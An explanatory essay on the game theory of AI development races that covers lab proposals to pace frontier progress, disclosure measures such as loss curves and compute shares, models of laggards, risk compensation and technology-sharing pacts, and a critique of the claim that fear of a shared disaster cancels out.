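Fudenberg and Koh begin the July paper with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

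In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei stressed that this did not mean halting progress, so the proposal is closer to the game with adjustable speeds than to the one in which firms stop for good. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

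Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, though, each side does better by racing even if the other holds back, so reliable evidence about rivals would not change what companies do. If the leaders mean what they say, their situation is closer to the middle range of the pacing game, where a company would slow down if it could rely on its rivals to do the same. Reliable evidence could then be enough to change what companies do. But a leader can easily say this without meaning it, so these statements are weak evidence of which situation the companies are in.

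Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and would check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this first step without waiting for its rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that such evaluators could make pacing easier by shortening or removing the lag before rivals learn about a company's internal progress.

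An article in Lawfare argues that an agreement between companies to pause might violate antitrust law, even if the companies could verify it.

#### What the companies would need to reveal

Evaluators could in principle report a company's conduct without revealing its capabilities or methods, but an early example shows how difficult this may be. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Rivals can't check most of the evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgment.

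OpenAI accepted more disclosure when its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits would work much like the safety threshold in the pacing game.

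Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to do things such as solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its models more capable while staying within a limit based only on loss.

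Other measures show more directly what a company is doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The share of computing power used to improve capabilities would be a fairly direct sign of whether a company had slowed down, if everyone agreed on what to count.

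Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to give such a definition. They want it to hold up even if companies relabel their work to avoid the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. They note that counting all of a company's work would be simpler but leave the company no uncounted computing power for improving safety.

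## What changes when waiting makes the technology safer

In the pacing game, safety improves at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe make learning part of the race. Two states study a powerful technology, and in every period each decides whether to deploy it now or wait to understand the dangers better.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. A state can deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge is dangerous, while deploying a version one level below is much safer. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can win without any danger.

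Below level 3, an attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly and let the race continue. If both states deploy, the one with the stronger version goes first. The payoffs are those of the original game minus 1: 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster.

### When a laggard gambles

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The following example uses the settings of one of the researchers' charts, with the weaker version ending the race in 14 per cent of attempts:

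| Attempt | Wins | Causes a disaster | Fails harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard deploys the weaker version | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Leader deploys the weaker version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Leader deploys the stronger version | 14% | 11% | 75% |

The laggard gambles once enmity, e, rises above roughly 0.79, even though its attempt is nearly four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. A harmless failure leaves it roughly where it was, so only the other 14 per cent of cases affect its decision. Disasters make up 11 of those 14 percentage points, so an attempt that ends the race brings the laggard an average loss of 11/14, or about 0.79. If it holds back, it will almost certainly lose the race, which brings a loss of about e.

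At e = 0.5 the laggard waits, the leader deploys the weaker version, and the calculated chance that the race ends in disaster is about 7 per cent. At e = 0.9 the laggard gambles and the chance rises to 41 per cent.

If the laggard then reaches level 2, the risk drops back to 7 per cent, even at e = 0.9. The former laggard can now deploy the weaker version with a 1 per cent chance of disaster instead of 11 per cent. It also has an even chance of winning, so it no longer needs to take a large risk.

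A laggard is dangerous in this way only if its technology works reasonably well. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that the gap is riskier than a tie when both enmity and the effectiveness of the weaker version are high. When either is lower, the laggard stays out unless it catches up, and a tie is riskier. If enmity is very low (below about 0.14 in the example), both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.

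### Why a small gap can now be safer

The original rule sets the leader's safety at Δ/e, so a small gap is dangerous only because a close second team forces the leader to cut safety. Here the laggard can deploy on its own, however careful the leader is, and as it catches up, it gains knowledge that makes the same technology safer.

In both models, a laggard with no real chance of winning leaves the leader free to be careful. Their results differ for a capable laggard with a bitter rival, and the difference depends on whether a state that is behind can cause a disaster before the leader finishes. That seems likely for weapons or for AI systems already in use, but it is less likely if only the most advanced project could build anything dangerous.

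The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it compares a gap with a tie but shows little about how the size of a gap matters. The researchers also look only at the safest equilibrium in each case. They report similar results when mastering the technology brings no added safety, when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it, and when more than two states compete.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model implies that outsiders might make a race safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead. They advise against treating this as a general policy, because a little help could turn a harmless laggard into a capable one, which is the most dangerous kind. They think reducing enmity may work better, since it never raises the risk in their model.

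### How safer technology can lead to riskier use

When an activity becomes safer, people sometimes take more risks, a response called **risk compensation**. In this model, risk compensation can outweigh the benefit of safety research.

The next example uses the settings of two other charts. Deploying one level below a state's knowledge always carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The danger of deploying at the limit of its knowledge varies, and one state starts ahead. These are the calculated chances that the race ends in disaster:

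| Danger of deploying at the limit | Overall risk, e = 0.3 | Overall risk, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 35% | 4% | 8% |

At e = 0.3 and a danger of 25 per cent, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and if they draw level they use only the cautious version. If researchers then reduce the danger to 16 per cent, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they can, and the overall risk rises from 4 to 17 per cent. Even if the powerful version became as safe as the cautious one, the overall risk would be about 5 per cent.

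At e = 0.6 the same improvement reduces the overall risk from 27 to 17 per cent, because the states were already deploying their most powerful versions. Risk compensation also occurs among bitter rivals, but it starts at a higher level of danger, as the jump from 8 to 27 per cent shows.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had held back from fielding because they feared horrific mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to field. The researchers suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

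The jumps in the table are sudden because the two decision-makers are identical and have only a handful of options. Real governments would not all change their minds at the same point, so the effect would probably be more gradual. In Gan's model, where laboratories adjust their speed continuously, risk compensation reduces the benefit but does not eliminate it. Across the improvements in safety research that Gan tested, faster racing offset between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

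### Trading other technology for restraint

In a companion paper, Stafford and Trager ask whether the leader could persuade the laggard to leave the race. Both states can pay for research, which produces useful discoveries and may eventually lead to a transformative AI that gives one of them a lasting advantage. Research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the laggard keeps advancing but the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to the race permanently. Keeping the gap constant avoids a problem in the original game, where sharing can narrow the gap between teams and so make them more reckless.

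The laggard wants this deal when it is far behind, because it has little chance of winning and saves the cost of research. The leader wants it when the laggard is close, because a race would then be a real threat. In one worked example the results are:

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard keeps the deal | Leader keeps the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Pact holds |
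| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research without a deal. If the discoveries are less valuable, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, either because the laggard gives up by itself or because the leader will share to avoid the laggard's accidents. If they are too valuable, no gap prevents a race.

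Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. When the researchers made losing the race for transformative AI a quarter as bad as in the example, the laggard would accept a pact however far behind it was, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to offer one.

Paying the laggard to stop works in some cases, but it lets the gap between the laggard and the leader grow. Once the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the money and race while it still can. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard stays close enough to threaten a race.

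The pact does not always need good monitoring. A laggard that researched in secret would still have to pay for the work and might reveal itself by causing an accident, so in some cases cheating is not worthwhile. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share discoveries on a fixed schedule. This arrangement can easily fail, because an honest leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share.

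The model for this bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology, but other countries objected to giving up weapons for nothing in return. The final text, approved in 1968, promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Historians dispute how much this was a deliberate trade. Some studies found that civilian help made countries more likely to seek a bomb, although joining the treaty made them less likely to start a weapons programme.

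A similar pact for AI would need a clear line between the technology the leader shares and the technology the laggard gives up. Nuclear technology has such a line, though an imperfect one, between reactors and bombs. The line would be harder to draw for general-purpose AI models because the same system may do both harmless and dangerous work.

### The argument that disaster cancels out

In all these models, fear of disaster restrains the competitors to some degree. Tan, in the paper on strategic preemption first posted in December 2025, argues that once a race is under way, the prospect of a shared disaster does not restrain them at all, however terrible it would be.

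Suppose a successful AI is worth V to the side that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability s, and a disaster costs each side D. A side then compares two payoffs:

- deploying first: sV − (1 − s)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − s)D

The expected harm, (1 − s)D, appears in both. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

**gain from deploying first = sV − I**

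and D has gone. Take s = 0.8, V = 100, I = 10 and D = 1,000. Deploying gives −130 and letting the rival deploy gives −200, so deploying is better by 70. If D were 10,000, the payoffs would be −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying would still be better by 70.

With D at 1,000, a side will deploy first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse disaster raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so the region grows.

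#### What the cancellation assumes

The algebra is correct, but it compares only two futures, and someone deploys the same dangerous AI in both. So the argument needs three assumptions: the rival will deploy at once if this side does not, the rival's AI would be equally dangerous, and a disaster would hurt both sides equally. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state can preserve the peace by not striking first, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

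Yet in Tan's own model, more research time makes AI safer. The comparison leaves out the possibility that both sides use that time. To include it, let q be the chance that the rival deploys now if this side holds back. Otherwise both continue their research, safety rises from s to s′, and each has an even chance of deploying first later. The gain from deploying now becomes

sV − I − (1 − q)(s′V − I)/2 − **(1 − q)(s′ − s)D**

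The last term is the reduction in expected harm from holding back. It disappears only if the rival is certain to deploy (q = 1) or if waiting teaches nobody anything (s′ = s). If safety would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 and the other values stay the same, the calculated thresholds are:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Harm above which holding back is better |
|---|---|
| 100% | No amount is enough |
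| 90% | 6,600 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 0% | 300 |

So the size of the disaster matters once a side's own restraint might lower the total risk. The rival faces the same choice, so each side's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. If each is sure the other will deploy, both deploy however large D is, but if each expects the other to wait, both wait whenever D is above 300.

Tan assumes that, by default, a rival will accelerate once a race has begun, which may be right near the end of a bitter race. Tan accepts that the leader would go back to weighing the danger if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, but warns that the same monitoring could set off a sprint if a laggard learned that the leader was about to finish. In the pacing game of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where restraint reduces the danger, a high enough hazard rules out permanent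 racing.

#### When one side's AI is more dangerous

The cancellation also fails if the two sides' systems are not equally safe. If a side's own AI would be safe with probability 0.7 and its rival's with probability 0.8, the gain from deploying first is 60 − 0.1D, so the side does better to let its rival win when the harm D exceeds 600. The weaker team in the original game is in this position because it has to be more reckless than the leader to win. A worse disaster therefore makes that team more careful, which the original model represents as lower enmity.

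The effect reverses for a side that thinks its own AI is safer. With the two probabilities swapped, the gain is 70 + 0.1D, so greater fear of disaster is a reason to hurry. Tan calls the 0.1D term a "saviour premium". Each side can believe it is the more careful one, though at least one must be mistaken, so both may speed up for this reason.

#### A model in which fear does stop the race

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion to Tan's. In their model, two states choose between racing, which carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and pausing to make the technology safe. Pausing makes a state less likely to win, but if the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does.

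The original model's scale can already represent catastrophes that outweigh the value of winning, although Roussel and colleagues present them as an addition. If losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, the earlier formula gives e = 0.25.

Their model also has two less reassuring cases. In one, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. In the other, the leader pauses and the laggard races, much like the frustrated laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The researchers cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence that states are moving towards a pause. These show growing concern among experts and the public but are weak evidence of how governments would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival.

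#### Making the first mover pay

Tan proposes that a developer deposit money before deploying an AI and lose it if the AI is released without independent safety certification. The rival would lose no deposit, so this cost would not cancel out and would count against deploying first. Tan calculates that the deposit must equal 2D to make the developer take account of the harm to both sides. For a global catastrophe, nobody could pay that much.

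The required sum may be smaller than this. In Tan's formula, the developer pays only when the AI proves unsafe, but under the written proposal it loses the deposit for any uncertified release, whether or not harm follows. Because that loss is certain, it needs to equal only the expected harm to both sides, 2(1 − s)D. In the example with D = 1,000 and s = 0.8, that is 400 instead of 2,000. If D meant human extinction, the sum would still be far more than a developer could pay.

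Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules, because D cancels out however high a side estimates it to be. That follows only if the rival is certain to deploy. If there is an even chance that the rival will wait, an accident that raised a side's estimate of D from 500 to 2,000 would be enough to make that side hold back.
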